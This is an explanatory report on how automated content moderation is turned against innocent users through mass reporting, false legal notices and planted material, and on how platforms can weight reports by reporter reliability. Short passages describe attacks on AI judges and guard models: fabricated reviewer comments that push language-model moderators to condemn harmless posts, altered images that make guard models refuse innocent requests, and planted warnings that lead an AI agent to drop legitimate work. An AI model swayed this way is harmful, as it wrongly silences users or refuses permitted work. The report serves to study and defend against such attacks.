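# Turning automated moderation against legitimate speech and rivals

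## How automated moderation decides, and how it can be turned on the innocent

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and accounts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms do much of it with software because people cannot keep up with the volume. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to log their decisions to remove or restrict content, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms for a six-month period in 2026. Platforms marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated. According to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), AI does about half of the review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted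 AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year.

Software that removes content in response to signals will remove the wrong content when somebody feeds it false ones. A shopkeeper who wants a rival's page gone, or a politician who wants a critic's video gone, can make the platform's systems treat the target as a rule-breaker without breaking into anything. A deliberate attempt to make a detector flag legitimate content is called a false-positive attack. False reports and false legal claims can also get content removed, without fooling a detector.

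The examples in this table all concern one invented video, in which a customer complains about a gym's contracts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report (or flag) | A user's complaint to a platform that a post or account breaks its rules | A viewer taps "Report" under the video and picks "harassment" |
| Notice | A complaint under a law, which the platform has legal reasons to act on | The gym's owner sends a copyright form claiming the footage as his own |
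| Detector | Any automatic tool that marks content or behaviour as a violation | A model that scores speech for threats gives the soundtrack 0.97 out of 1 |
| Hash matching | Comparing a short fingerprint of a file with a list of fingerprints of banned files | The platform computes the video's fingerprint and finds it on no list |
| False positive | An innocent item marked as a violation | The "threat" was the customer joking that the fees would kill him |
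| Strike | A recorded violation that counts towards suspension of an account | The platform removes the video, and the customer's account now carries one strike |

### One post, from upload to appeal

Automated detectors usually check a post before any person sees it. Meta, for example, checks posts against its rules when users publish them. Some detectors match posts against files already identified as banned, and others classify content. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, describes two kinds of fingerprint used for matching. An exact hash such as SHA-256 in practice matches only an identical file. A perceptual hash still matches after someone crops, resizes or slightly alters a picture, but this tolerance means that two unrelated pictures can occasionally match, which is called a collision.

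Classifiers estimate how closely previously unseen material resembles past violations. Google uses both classifiers and matching against known files to find child sexual abuse material. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, wrote that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known files, and that trained staff reviewed each newly flagged image before Google reported it.

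Platforms handle user reports differently. On YouTube, a report is anonymous to other users and does not take a video down by itself. If reviewers find no violation, YouTube says, "no amount of reporting will change that". Meta says its software may settle a report without human review when it can analyse the content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. This should reduce mistakes by detectors, but it also gives more influence to anyone willing to file a false report.

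The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the American procedure for copyright notices. To be sure of keeping its "safe harbor", the protection from paying damages for what its users copy, a platform that receives a complete notice must remove the material quickly and then tell the user. The platform doesn't have to test whether the claim is true at any step. If the user sends a counter-notice, the material comes back 10 to 14 business days later unless the claimant goes to court. Compliance is voluntary, but a large host has every reason to keep its safe harbor.

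Meta ranks the content that detectors and users have flagged by severity, by how fast it is spreading and by how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove an item when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. YouTube describes the same split and says that in most cases its detectors only pass the item to a trained reviewer. A harmless post that scores just below the confidence threshold for removal therefore goes to a person, who will often keep it up, while one that scores slightly higher may be removed without human review.

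A removal often brings a penalty for the account as well. YouTube typically gives a warning for the first violation. The next violation brings a strike and a one-week upload ban, and a second strike within 90 days brings a two-week ban. A third strike in the same period can end the channel permanently. "Severe abuse" can end it immediately without warning, so an attacker who makes the gravest accusation may need to succeed only once. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes how the chat platform handles child abuse imagery. Software first removes the matching file, then staff review it and permanently ban the account if they confirm the match.

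The last stage is the appeal, and many appeals succeed. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own channels, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). This doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. This outside check is weakest for account suspensions, the heaviest penalty. In the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content that the dispute body needs to judge them, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

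### Attacks, evasion, mistakes and bad rules

Most research on fooling moderation concerns evasion, or getting banned content through. Security researchers have long distinguished this from attacks that harm legitimate users. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls it an integrity violation when malicious items pass as legitimate, and an availability violation when an attack denies legitimate users a service, for instance by causing the classifier to label their material malicious. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) records two terms that social media researchers have used for the abuse of reporting tools, "falsified abuse flagging" and "user-generated warfare".

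A moderation system that resists evasion may still be easy to trick into flagging harmless posts, so an operator who tests only for evasion learns little about false accusations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had language models judge whether posts were hateful, then showed each model a fabricated comment from a supposed human reviewer arguing for the opposite verdict. The strongest version of the comment combined a shifted definition of hate with an invented explanation. It cut GPT-5.1's accuracy in one dataset from 76% to 61% on hateful posts and from 77% to 45% on harmless ones. Most of the models were easier to push towards condemning harmless posts than towards clearing hateful ones, though Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

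Honest moderation errors are common, so any claim of an attack has to be weighed against how often they occur. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in an earlier quarter Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures are compatible because the second measures mistakes as a share of all posts, not just those Meta acted on. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, 0.1% could still mean more than a hundred million mistakes.

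Some wrongful removals have ordinary causes. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. Others come from software that misses nuance, especially outside English, Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints and Meta's reply that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Meta's *False Positive Volume* lists "adversarial attacks" among the things that can raise the number of false positives, but the measure covers every wrongful removal, whatever the cause, so a rise does not by itself show that an attack took place.

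Bad rules are a separate problem from detector errors. If a platform forbids all nudity and its detector removes a photograph of a classical statue, the detector may have applied the rule correctly, and the remedy is a better rule. This matters because platforms mostly enforce their own rules, which accounted for 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. The distinction is not always clear, because a hostile group can search someone's old posts for technical breaches of an overbroad rule and report each one. The reports are then accurate, and the platform has made no false positive under its own rules, but the group has still used moderation to silence someone.

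### What an attacker needs

An attack is worthwhile when the attacker can produce a signal at little cost, the system acts on the signal before checking it, and the penalty harms the target more than the signal costs the attacker. As a rough model, let *c* be the cost of a false signal, *p* the chance that the platform punishes the target because of it, and *H* the value the attacker places on the resulting harm. The attack is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *c*. Raising *c* or lowering *p* or *H* makes it less so.

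Reporting content takes little effort and carries little risk. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), a study of the question site Yahoo Answers, noted that reporting took only a few steps and that the site did not penalise users for false reports. Legal complaints are riskier in theory, since a claimant who lies in an American copyright notice can owe damages and legal fees, but platforms seem to punish few people for false notices. Kieran Maynard, a blogger who added up the largest platforms' EU figures for the second half of 2025, counted 438 suspensions for manifestly unfounded notices and about 1.65 million for manifestly unfounded complaints, which here means appeals. A gap that wide probably reflects a difference in enforcement, though it could also mean that false notices are rare.

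A platform can make false reporting harder by requiring complainants to identify themselves or by taking reporting rights away from people who abuse them. If an account loses those rights after a handful of false reports, an attacker has to keep buying or creating new accounts. But these measures also burden honest users. On Yahoo Answers, most reports turned out to be valid, so making reporting much harder would have mainly hindered users who were helping.

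Checking before acting reduces *p* directly. If a competent person looks at the gym video before anything happens to it, a thousand false reports only waste some staff time. But real threats and scams stay up while they wait for review, which is why platforms keep instant removal for some categories. Reviewers also have to judge the content itself, because treating the number of complaints as evidence lets the attacker's false reports influence the decision again.

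When penalties accumulate, repeated false complaints can bring down a channel even if reviewers are fairly careful. Suppose a platform that uses YouTube's system of a warning followed by strikes wrongly upholds only one false complaint in twenty. Eighty false complaints, each against a different video, would produce four wrongful decisions on average, enough for a warning and three strikes. If the strikes fall within 90 days and no appeal succeeds, the platform may remove the channel.

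Smaller or slower penalties reduce *H*. In 2023 Facebook moved its more severe penalties to the seventh strike. Meta argued in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) that this would be fairer to people it had wrongly penalised, such as someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" to a friend. An attacker now needs more successes to do the same damage, and the target has more time to notice and appeal. Real offenders get the same leniency. Defences can be combined, so none has to be sufficient alone. Halving *p*, halving *H* and doubling *c* leaves the attacker with an eighth of the original return per unit of cost.

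### The routes in

Attackers have five main ways to produce the false signal, and they differ in which part of the machinery goes wrong.

- User reports. A group, or one person with many accounts, reports a target who has broken no rule. An interviewee in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag posts, described friends and colleagues who lost their accounts after hostile people all reported them for spam "or something else fake".
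- Legal notices. The attacker claims a right, most often a copyright, in the target's work and relies on the platform's wish to keep its legal protection.
- Content built to trigger a detector. The attacker alters a harmless file so that a detector marks it as banned, then gets the target to post or store it.
- Violations planted on the target. Here the material may really be forbidden, and the platform's error is about who is responsible. A hijacked account is the obvious vehicle. Meta (2026) says that one of its newer systems stopped a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which a human reviewer might have dismissed one by one.
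- Material fed to AI guard models and agents. A guard model is an AI model that judges whether the inputs or outputs of another AI model are allowed. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered ordinary pictures, imperceptibly to people, so that guard models rejected the requests of users who had innocently included them. They call the result a "logical denial of service": the servers run normally, and the safety check turns the customers away. Text can do similar damage to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, if the agent reads a planted warning and abandons legitimate work.

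## Mass reporting: what floods of false reports achieve

Mass reporting means sending many false reports against one target so that the platform removes a post or suspends an account. Meta bans the practice and removes networks of people who work together to get something "incorrectly taken down from our platform" (Gleicher, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, 2021). Plenty of evidence shows that people organise such campaigns, but it is much harder to show that a campaign caused a particular removal, because usually only the platform knows why it acted.

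### How a campaign works

*Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) describes a mass-reporting network in Pakistan. Facebook let the Stanford University team examine part of the network three days before suspending it. Members reported accounts they considered hostile to Islam or to the Pakistani government and army, and some that belonged to Ahmadis, a religious minority. Leaders seem to have picked the targets in small private groups, one of which had only three members. They then sent larger groups links that opened Facebook's reporting page for each account, sometimes for as many as 80 profiles at once. One group required every member to keep at least two fake accounts for reporting and to write "Done" after each job. Some members used a browser extension that filed the reports for them. The volunteers' only reward was apparently the feeling of serving their country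 and their faith.

The organisers also have to choose an accusation. The Pakistani network often alleged hate speech or a fake account. Another group chose spam, impersonation and "suicide or self-injury", according to *The Insta-mafia*, a 2021 investigation by Kayser-Bril for AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. These charges probably suit an attacker well, even when the target is a teenager who posts selfies. A reviewer can't easily tell from a profile whether its owner is who they say they are, and a platform has good reason to act on a possible suicide risk before it is sure.

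Attackers can also create some evidence for their false reports. Many operators in a Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021 ran fake accounts posing as their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

If the target wins an appeal or opens a new account, the group can start again. Emma, a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 Instagram followers, told Kayser-Bril that people had reported her five or six times in two years and that she had always got her account back. Two days after they spoke, the account disappeared, and it was still missing two months later. Her username had appeared in a Telegram chat run by the second group, a few dozen teenagers who seemed to live mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Using a simple script and several accounts, a single member could report somebody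 hundreds of times. A 16-year-old member said that once Instagram had suspended an account, he would persuade Facebook that the account was his, take it over and sell it for $20 to $50.

### Who reports whom

Much of the documented mass reporting serves a government or a national cause. The Vietnamese network filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other government critics. It relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a purge of fake profiles would not have stopped it. Gleicher described the targets as government critics but did not say that the state ran the network. Hanoi responded by falsely claiming that Meta had removed "anti-state" accounts.

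Meta had already removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, that July. The group mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*. The following year, Meta removed a mass-reporting network in Indonesia, Nimmo and Agranovich wrote in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022*.

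In China, researchers have watched officials do the reporting themselves. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, by Zhang, Xu and Liu, draws on three months of fieldwork in 2022 at a county office of the internet regulator in eastern China, and on interviews there with 42 current and former staff. The office had seven employees and no authority to order a platform to delete anything, so its staff pressed the "Report" button like any other user. When that failed too often, they organised a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them civil servants on loan from other offices, who reported the same posts together. Few of the posts were seriously dissident. Staff targeted videos of teenagers smoking at school, newlyweds complaining about house prices and jokes about a new mayor's clothes.

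Both sides in the dispute over Kashmir have accused opponents of using mass reports to get accounts suspended. For *Proactive Blocking through the Automated Identification of Likely Harassers*, Gazia, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) interviewed six Kashmiri activists, two in Kashmir and four in the United States. Many said that Hindu nationalists had mass-reported them on Twitter and that suspensions had followed. Twitter also suspended Stand with Kashmir, a movement led by Kashmiris abroad, twice between January 2021 and December 2022. According to The Wire, Indian official sources blamed users in Pakistan for mass-reporting Indian accounts until platforms suspended them. Neither accusation comes with platform records, and one of the Kashmiri activists could only guess whether people or bots were doing the flagging.

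Twitter confirmed an attack in late 2021. On 30 November it banned users from posting pictures of private individuals without their consent, with exceptions for public events and newsworthy material. The rule was meant to protect people from harassment, but within days far-right activists in the United States were using it against people who had photographed them at rallies. Human Rights First (2021) found that leaders of an American neo-Nazi party had drawn up a list of 48 accounts for their followers to report. Fung (2021), in *Right-wing activists are openly ‘weaponizing’ Twitter’s new private media policy*, describes a Telegram message that listed dozens of targets and had more than 19,000 views. *Twitter's new privacy policy was abused in predictable ways, experts say* (Chambers, 2021) describes a user of the social network Gab who boasted of making over 50 reports in a day.

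Twitter locked out Samuel Braslow, a reporter for a Beverly Hills newspaper, over a video of a protest at a shopping mall. It also locked out Sean Beckner-Carmitchel, a videographer who covered anti-mask and anti-vaccine rallies. The company then admitted that it had received many "coordinated and malicious" reports and that its enforcement teams had made "several errors". Mickey Osterreicher, a lawyer for American press photographers, told Chambers that he knew of no left-wing abuse of the rule but that "it could easily be from people on the left". Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy* argues that people will always abuse any tool for taking content down, so a platform that writes a rule also needs a plan for handling false complaints.

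Creators who earn their living from their audiences have reason to fear competitors as well as political enemies. Adonay Berhane has 5.4 million followers on TikTok, more than any other creator in Ethiopia. In March 2026, after TikTok had removed much of his content for alleged violations, he warned that a new video might be his last on the platform. He blamed coordinated reporting. In *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, Sugebo (2026) writes that other Ethiopian creators tell similar stories, often about accounts with clean records that ran into trouble during a rivalry. Several believe they know of people who sell takedowns. Sugebo says these allegations still need verification.

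### How often the reports succeed

Organisers like to advertise their victories, and the Pakistani network claimed more than 200. Grossman and colleagues found 208 accounts that the network had reported and that were offline when they checked, but could not establish that the reports were the cause. Many of the accounts had deliberately insulting fake names, which Facebook forbids anyway. Two prominent targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still online. The count therefore includes justified suspensions along with any wrongful ones, and omits accounts that Facebook suspended and later restored.

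The AlgorithmWatch investigation has the same gap. Kayser-Bril identified about 400 targets in forty countries on lists that came with a Chrome extension made by a Pakistani group. They included Ahmadis, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of gay and transgender rights. The lists show how widely one small group chose its targets, but not whether its reports led to removals. One person listed, an atheist in Belfast, didn't know whether the group had ever attacked him, since Facebook gave people no information about reports against them. Kayser-Bril also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, of whom 21 (28%) said the platform had blocked or suspended them at some point. This doesn't measure how often mass reporting works, because the sample was not representative and Facebook may have blocked some of the 21 for other reasons.

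Nguyen Van Dai, who founded a Vietnamese democracy group, told Radio Free Asia that abusers had got his Facebook account suspended five times in 2021, for about a month each time. If he is right about the cause, false reports kept him off Facebook for about five months that year.

Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed social media creators who had been mass reported and found that the attacks left them with few sources of help and restricted their access to the platform's own support. Trista Hendren, a publisher of feminist books in Norway, similarly told Kayser-Bril that Facebook's official procedures had never led to anything and that only personal contact with employees got a post or account back. Meisner and Kayser-Bril both chose people because they had suffered attacks, so their work shows a good deal about how attacks affect victims but very little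 about how many attacks fail.

The only real success rate comes from the Chinese office, whose team targeted 301 posts in one week and got 286 (95%) removed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this took several thousand individual reports, and they write that success rates this high were typical.

There are reasons to be careful with the figure, which comes from the office's own weekly summary, in a bureaucracy where good numbers help careers. The office also cultivated contacts at the platforms, and Zhang and colleagues partly credit those contacts. Chinese platforms may well be quicker to delete than foreign ones. But the fieldwork offers a rough comparison. The same staff's ordinary reports often failed, because the posts were too trivial to justify removal and platforms had learned to discount accounts that reported all the time. Organised reporting got similar posts removed, which is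 the best evidence available that the number of reports can change the result, at least on those platforms.

In reply to the Ethiopian allegations, TikTok (2026) said that Sugebo's article contained no concrete evidence of mass-reporting services beyond "a few anecdotal opinions", which is a fair criticism. TikTok also said that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. This is a weaker defence, because a video counts as restored only if TikTok reverses its own decision. The figure therefore leaves out creators who never appealed and appeals that TikTok wrongly rejected. A low average across all removals could also hide a high error rate among the few accounts targeted by mass reports.

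### Whether the number of reports matters

TikTok and YouTube say that they act on violations, regardless of the number of reports. Instagram also tells users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something.

One well-documented case supports them. A Facebook post depicted ethnic Serbs as rats, and users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta left the post up, and it gathered more than 380,000 views. About 40 moderators reviewed it and found no violation, according to *Knin cartoon*, a 2022 decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on some of Meta's hardest cases. Meta eventually removed the post, and the Board held that it had broken the hate speech rule all along. If Facebook had simply counted reports, 397 would surely have been enough to remove it.

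Facebook's review system also reduces the effect of sending many reports. VentureBeat reported that the system pools everything that users and software flag, then filters, ranks and deduplicates it before moderators see it. A thousand complaints about one photograph may therefore reach a moderator as a single item.

All this concerns the final judgement on a post, but a flood of reports can do harm before or around it. It might affect which posts get reviewed. Meta doesn't list the number of reports among the factors it says it uses to rank its queue, but reports could influence the ranking if the type of violation users select raises the severity score, or if many complaints make a violation look more likely. Meta said in 2020 that its teams would become less likely to review minor complaints about posts that few people see. A single false report against a small account may go nowhere, so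 an attacker gains something by pushing it up the queue. The gain is limited, because a competent reviewer will clear an innocent post.

Automatic thresholds would make false reports more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues write that most social media platforms have algorithms that react when several users report a post within a short time, after which either software or a person takes it down. An official in the office believed that with enough simultaneous reports, the companies skipped the review and the stated reason no longer mattered. The official did not work at those companies, but the office's results were consistent with this account.

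Western platforms deny that they remove posts in this way. Their denials would still be true of a platform that used report counts to trigger temporary measures. Suppose a platform hides any post that gets 30 reports until someone can review it, which takes six hours. If the post is a breaking news video and the reviewer clears it, the number of reports hasn't decided the outcome, but the video was hidden when most people would have watched it. There is also some second-hand evidence of less visible penalties. An online marketer told AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed that the company can reduce the reach of frequently reported accounts. An Instagram user who ran her own experiment found her posts missing from the app's "explore" tab after someone reported her, though one user's test can't rule out coincidence.

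A large volume of reports can also help an attacker by giving reviewers more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each review of an innocent post has a 2% chance of ending in a wrongful removal, and that the reviews are independent. The chance that all *n* reviews go right is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful removal is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64% for 50 reviews. The risk grows with the number of reviews even though the reviewers remain equally accurate and the platform can truthfully say that each of them judged only the content.

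The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which the rat cartoon shows can be badly wrong. In the Board's reading, 40 moderators in a row got the same post wrong, probably because they were all applying the same guidance in the same way. With a 2% error rate and independent mistakes, that would practically never happen. Mistakes cluster on difficult posts. Suppose nine innocent posts in ten are so plain that no reviewer gets them wrong, while reviewers wrongly remove the tenth 20% of the time; the average error rate is still 2%.

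| Number of reviews | Every post has a 2% error rate | Mixed posts, target chosen at random | Mixed posts, attacker picks a hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | Over 99% |

*Chance of at least one wrongful removal of an innocent post.*

Repeatedly reporting a random post achieves much less than the simple formula suggests, because after about ten reviews most of the hard-to-judge posts have already been removed and the clearly acceptable ones will stay up. But attackers don't choose posts at random. The activists who exploited Twitter's picture rule had found a class of posts that were hard to judge, because a reviewer had to decide whether a stranger at a rally was a private individual and whether the picture was newsworthy. Twitter told ABC News that it reviewed reported pictures before taking any action, but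 it still got several wrong.

Meta trains its software on every decision its reviewers make, so a mistaken removal could also make the software slightly more likely to flag similar posts.

The obvious remedy is for the platform to keep track of its own decisions. Chad Loder, an anti-fascist activist, tweeted a photograph of a participant in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Somebody reported the tweet and Twitter restored it on appeal, but somebody reported it again the same day and Twitter locked Loder's account a second time. Meta handles repeat reports better. Once its reviewers have cleared a post a certain number of times, software automatically rejects further reports, as the Oversight Board explained in the cartoon case. If the limit were three reviews, the risk in the simple version of the example would drop from 64% to 6%. The drawback is that a wrong decision to leave a post up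 becomes hard to reopen, as happened with the cartoon.

A limit of that kind protects one post at a time, but most accounts have hundreds of posts. The Pakistani organisers told their followers to report a target's profile photo, cover photo and other items separately. If followers report fifty different posts, each gets its own first review, and at a 2% error rate the chance of at least one wrongful removal is again 64%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is more reasonable for fifty different posts than for fifty reviews of the same picture.

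To stop this, a platform has to consider who is reporting as well as what they report. The Chinese platforms did this by giving less weight to reports from habitual complainers' accounts, which caused the county office real trouble. When Zhang and colleagues arrived for their fieldwork, the office's staff were delighted because the researchers' phones were full of social media accounts that had never reported anyone.

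## Weighing reports by who sends them

The Chinese platforms discounted frequent complainers, which is a crude version of a sound idea: a report should count only as far as it helps to tell violations from innocent posts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far that is:

*odds of a violation after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

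A report's likelihood ratio is the chance of getting it on a violation divided by the chance of getting it on an innocent post. Suppose 1 post in 100 is a violation, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and the ratio is 50. One report raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 50 again, to 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

Now suppose that twenty people report everything a certain journalist posts. They would report a post whether or not it broke the rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a violation stays at 1%. A platform that mistook them for independent users would multiply the odds by 50 for each of the twenty reports and become practically certain of a violation.

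Many groups fall in between. Twenty friends might report whatever one careful member points out in their group chat. Only that member has judged the post, so the twenty reports provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability is 34%.

These calculations leave out everyone who saw the post and did nothing. Suppose 5% of viewers report a violation and 0.1% report an innocent post, which again gives a ratio of 50. An innocent video with a million views will get about 1,000 reports from people who honestly misjudge it, while a real violation with 1,000 views will get 50. In *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017) therefore count silence as evidence too. Each silent viewer here multiplies the odds of a violation by about 0.951, so a hundred of them would lower the probability after two reports from 96% to about 14%.

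### Learning which reporters are reliable

A platform has to estimate these ratios from the outcomes of earlier reports. Yahoo Answers had this data because human inspectors checked the reports. Users who filed many reports generally had many upheld, with a correlation of 0.80 for reports on questions and 0.92 for reports on answers, according to *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*.

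*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) models a site where every post is either good or bad and users rate posts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rater is right with some fixed probability, unknown to the site, and raters make their mistakes independently. A site that knows nothing about any of the raters can only guess, because the votes would look the same if every good post were bad and every reliable rater unreliable. Knowing in advance the identity of one rater who is right more than half the time is enough to tell these two cases apart, even if the site doesn't know how accurate that rater is.

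Accurate raters tend to agree with one another, so their votes split the posts into two groups. The algorithm finds the split that best accounts for all the votes. (It takes the signs of the top eigenvector of UUᵀ, where U is a table with a row for each post and a column for each rater.) It then labels the groups "good" and "bad" in whichever way better matches the known rater's votes.

How well this works depends on the raters' competence, which Ghosh and colleagues define as (2ψ − 1)² for a rater who is right with probability ψ. Competence is 1 for someone who is always right, 0.36 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Take *n* raters with average competence κ, and *T* posts. The corrected version of the paper proves that, when *n* and *T* are large enough, the share of misjudged posts is at most

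6 √( log *n* · log(4/η) / (*c*κ*n*) ) + 2 / (κ*T*)

with probability at least 1 − η, where *c* is a constant. More raters, better raters and more posts all reduce the error. The method needs less data in practice than the formula suggests. In simulations with 100 raters and 1,000 posts, the error rate fell to a few percent even when average competence was quite low.

Once the site has estimated each rater's accuracy, ψ, it can judge new posts by a weighted vote, giving each rater a weight of ½ log(ψ / (1 − ψ)). This is closely related to Bayes' rule, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.10 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.20, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. Raters who vote at random get zero, and those who are usually wrong get a negative weight, so the site counts their votes as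 evidence for the opposite.

The model suits spam better than politics. Ghosh and colleagues had unambiguous abuse in mind, such as malicious links. On disputed political posts, votes may split mainly between two camps, and the site would then treat as right whichever camp the "known good" rater sides with.

Collusion also weakens the guarantee quickly. If *b* raters coordinate their votes, the maximum error grows by 6*b*/(κ*n*), where κ and *n* now refer to the honest raters. If the honest raters are right 80% of the time, one colluder for every 100 of them raises the maximum error by 17 percentage points, and six make the guarantee worthless. These are worst cases, and the real damage may be much smaller.

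Most large platforms employ reviewers, so they have more evidence to use than the reports of one good rater. Tschiatschek and colleagues use expert verdicts to estimate each user's chance of flagging a fake story and chance of flagging a true one, since some people flag too much and others too little. They simulated this on a network of 4,039 Facebook users in which 25 stories appeared each round and experts could check five. The system that learned each user's accuracy stayed effective even when most users were adversaries, while a version that assumed the same accuracy for everyone got worse as the share of honest users fell. However, the simulated adversaries' consistency made the system's task easier, since they were wrong 90% of the time and never tried to look reliable.

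Experts also have to check some reports from users whose accuracy is still unknown. Suppose a platform knows that Ann is slightly better than chance, while Ben could be always right or always wrong. If it acts only on its best estimates, it will keep following Ann and never learn whether Ben is reliable. Tschiatschek and colleagues avoid this by drawing each user's accuracy at random from the range that the evidence allows, so that experts sometimes check Ben's reports.

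Records of how accurate users' past reports were help only if some users are reliably good at reporting. According to Tschiatschek and colleagues, Freeman's 2017 study of LinkedIn found that only a small number of users were good at spotting fake accounts and remained so over time.

Email providers face a similar problem with spam reports. Cloudmark's *Reputation-Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a commercial filter that scores each message by the reputation of the people who reported it, then updates their reputations based on their record. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes such a system in full. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and new users start at 0. A useful report raises a user's trust by α × (1 − trust), at most once per period, such as a day. A mistake lowers it by β × trust. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, a fully trusted user who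 makes one mistake drops to 0.1 and needs at least 15 days of useful reports to get back to 0.8.

Zheleva and colleagues were mainly worried about spammers who vouch for their own mail, so their system lowers a user's trust for marking known spam as "not spam". They acknowledge that a user who reports every message as spam may never lose trust. A moderation platform that copied this design would also have to lower trust for rejected accusations, or false accusers would go unpunished.

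In a test on real reports from a large email provider, 34,803 trusted users caught 44% of the known spam that had got past the existing filter. This counted a message as caught if one trusted user reported it, and requiring more reports reduced the figure sharply. The amount of legitimate mail blocked matters more for judging the risk from false reports, but Zheleva and colleagues could not measure it because nobody had labelled the legitimate mail.

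### Detecting coordinated reports

A platform has to compare reports with one another to find out whether twenty accounts belong to one person or take instructions from one chat group, because individual records can't show this. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, looked for hijacked webmail accounts that spammers were using to vote "not spam" on their own messages. They identified 1.1 million suspects by clustering accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. LinkedIn also looks for groups of accounts that "look or act similarly", according to Social Media Today. Even with a false positive rate of 0.17%, a service with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them.

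People who report real abuse together are especially likely to be among them, because they leave much the same traces as attackers.

| Signal | In an attack | In an honest community | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst in time | An organiser shares a link and 200 reports arrive in ten minutes | Someone makes a threat in a live broadcast and 200 viewers report it | Did the reporters watch the post, or only open the reporting form? |
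| Shared targets | The same accounts keep reporting one critic | Members of a minority keep reporting a man who threatens them | Do they leave the target's harmless posts alone? |
| Similar wording | Followers paste the accusation they were given | A charity gives its members a template that cites the right rule | Does the accusation fit the post? |
| Account age | One person opens fifty accounts the night before | Parents join a site to report a page that mocks their children | Do the accounts do anything except report? |
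| Links between accounts | All the reports come from one device | Residents of a women's refuge share an internet connection | Do the accounts share a device, or only a network? |

Speed is weak evidence by itself. On Yahoo Answers, where most reports were valid, users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes.

Shared targets can also mislead. If two strangers each report 20 posts picked at random from ten million, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.00004 posts, so even two shared targets look like strong evidence of coordination. But two members of the same support forum may both read the same 100 posts and each report 20 of them. They would share four targets on average, even if they had never spoken. A fair test compares reporters with other people who saw the same posts.

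Evidence of coordination should therefore change how much weight the reports get, but it doesn't settle whether they are true. A platform can treat a linked group as a single reporter with its own record. The group's reports are informative if it reports a man's threats but not his holiday pictures, and uninformative if it reports both. In the earlier example, an honest group counted as one reporter still raises the probability to 34%, which is enough to justify a review. One independent report from outside the group would raise it to 96%.

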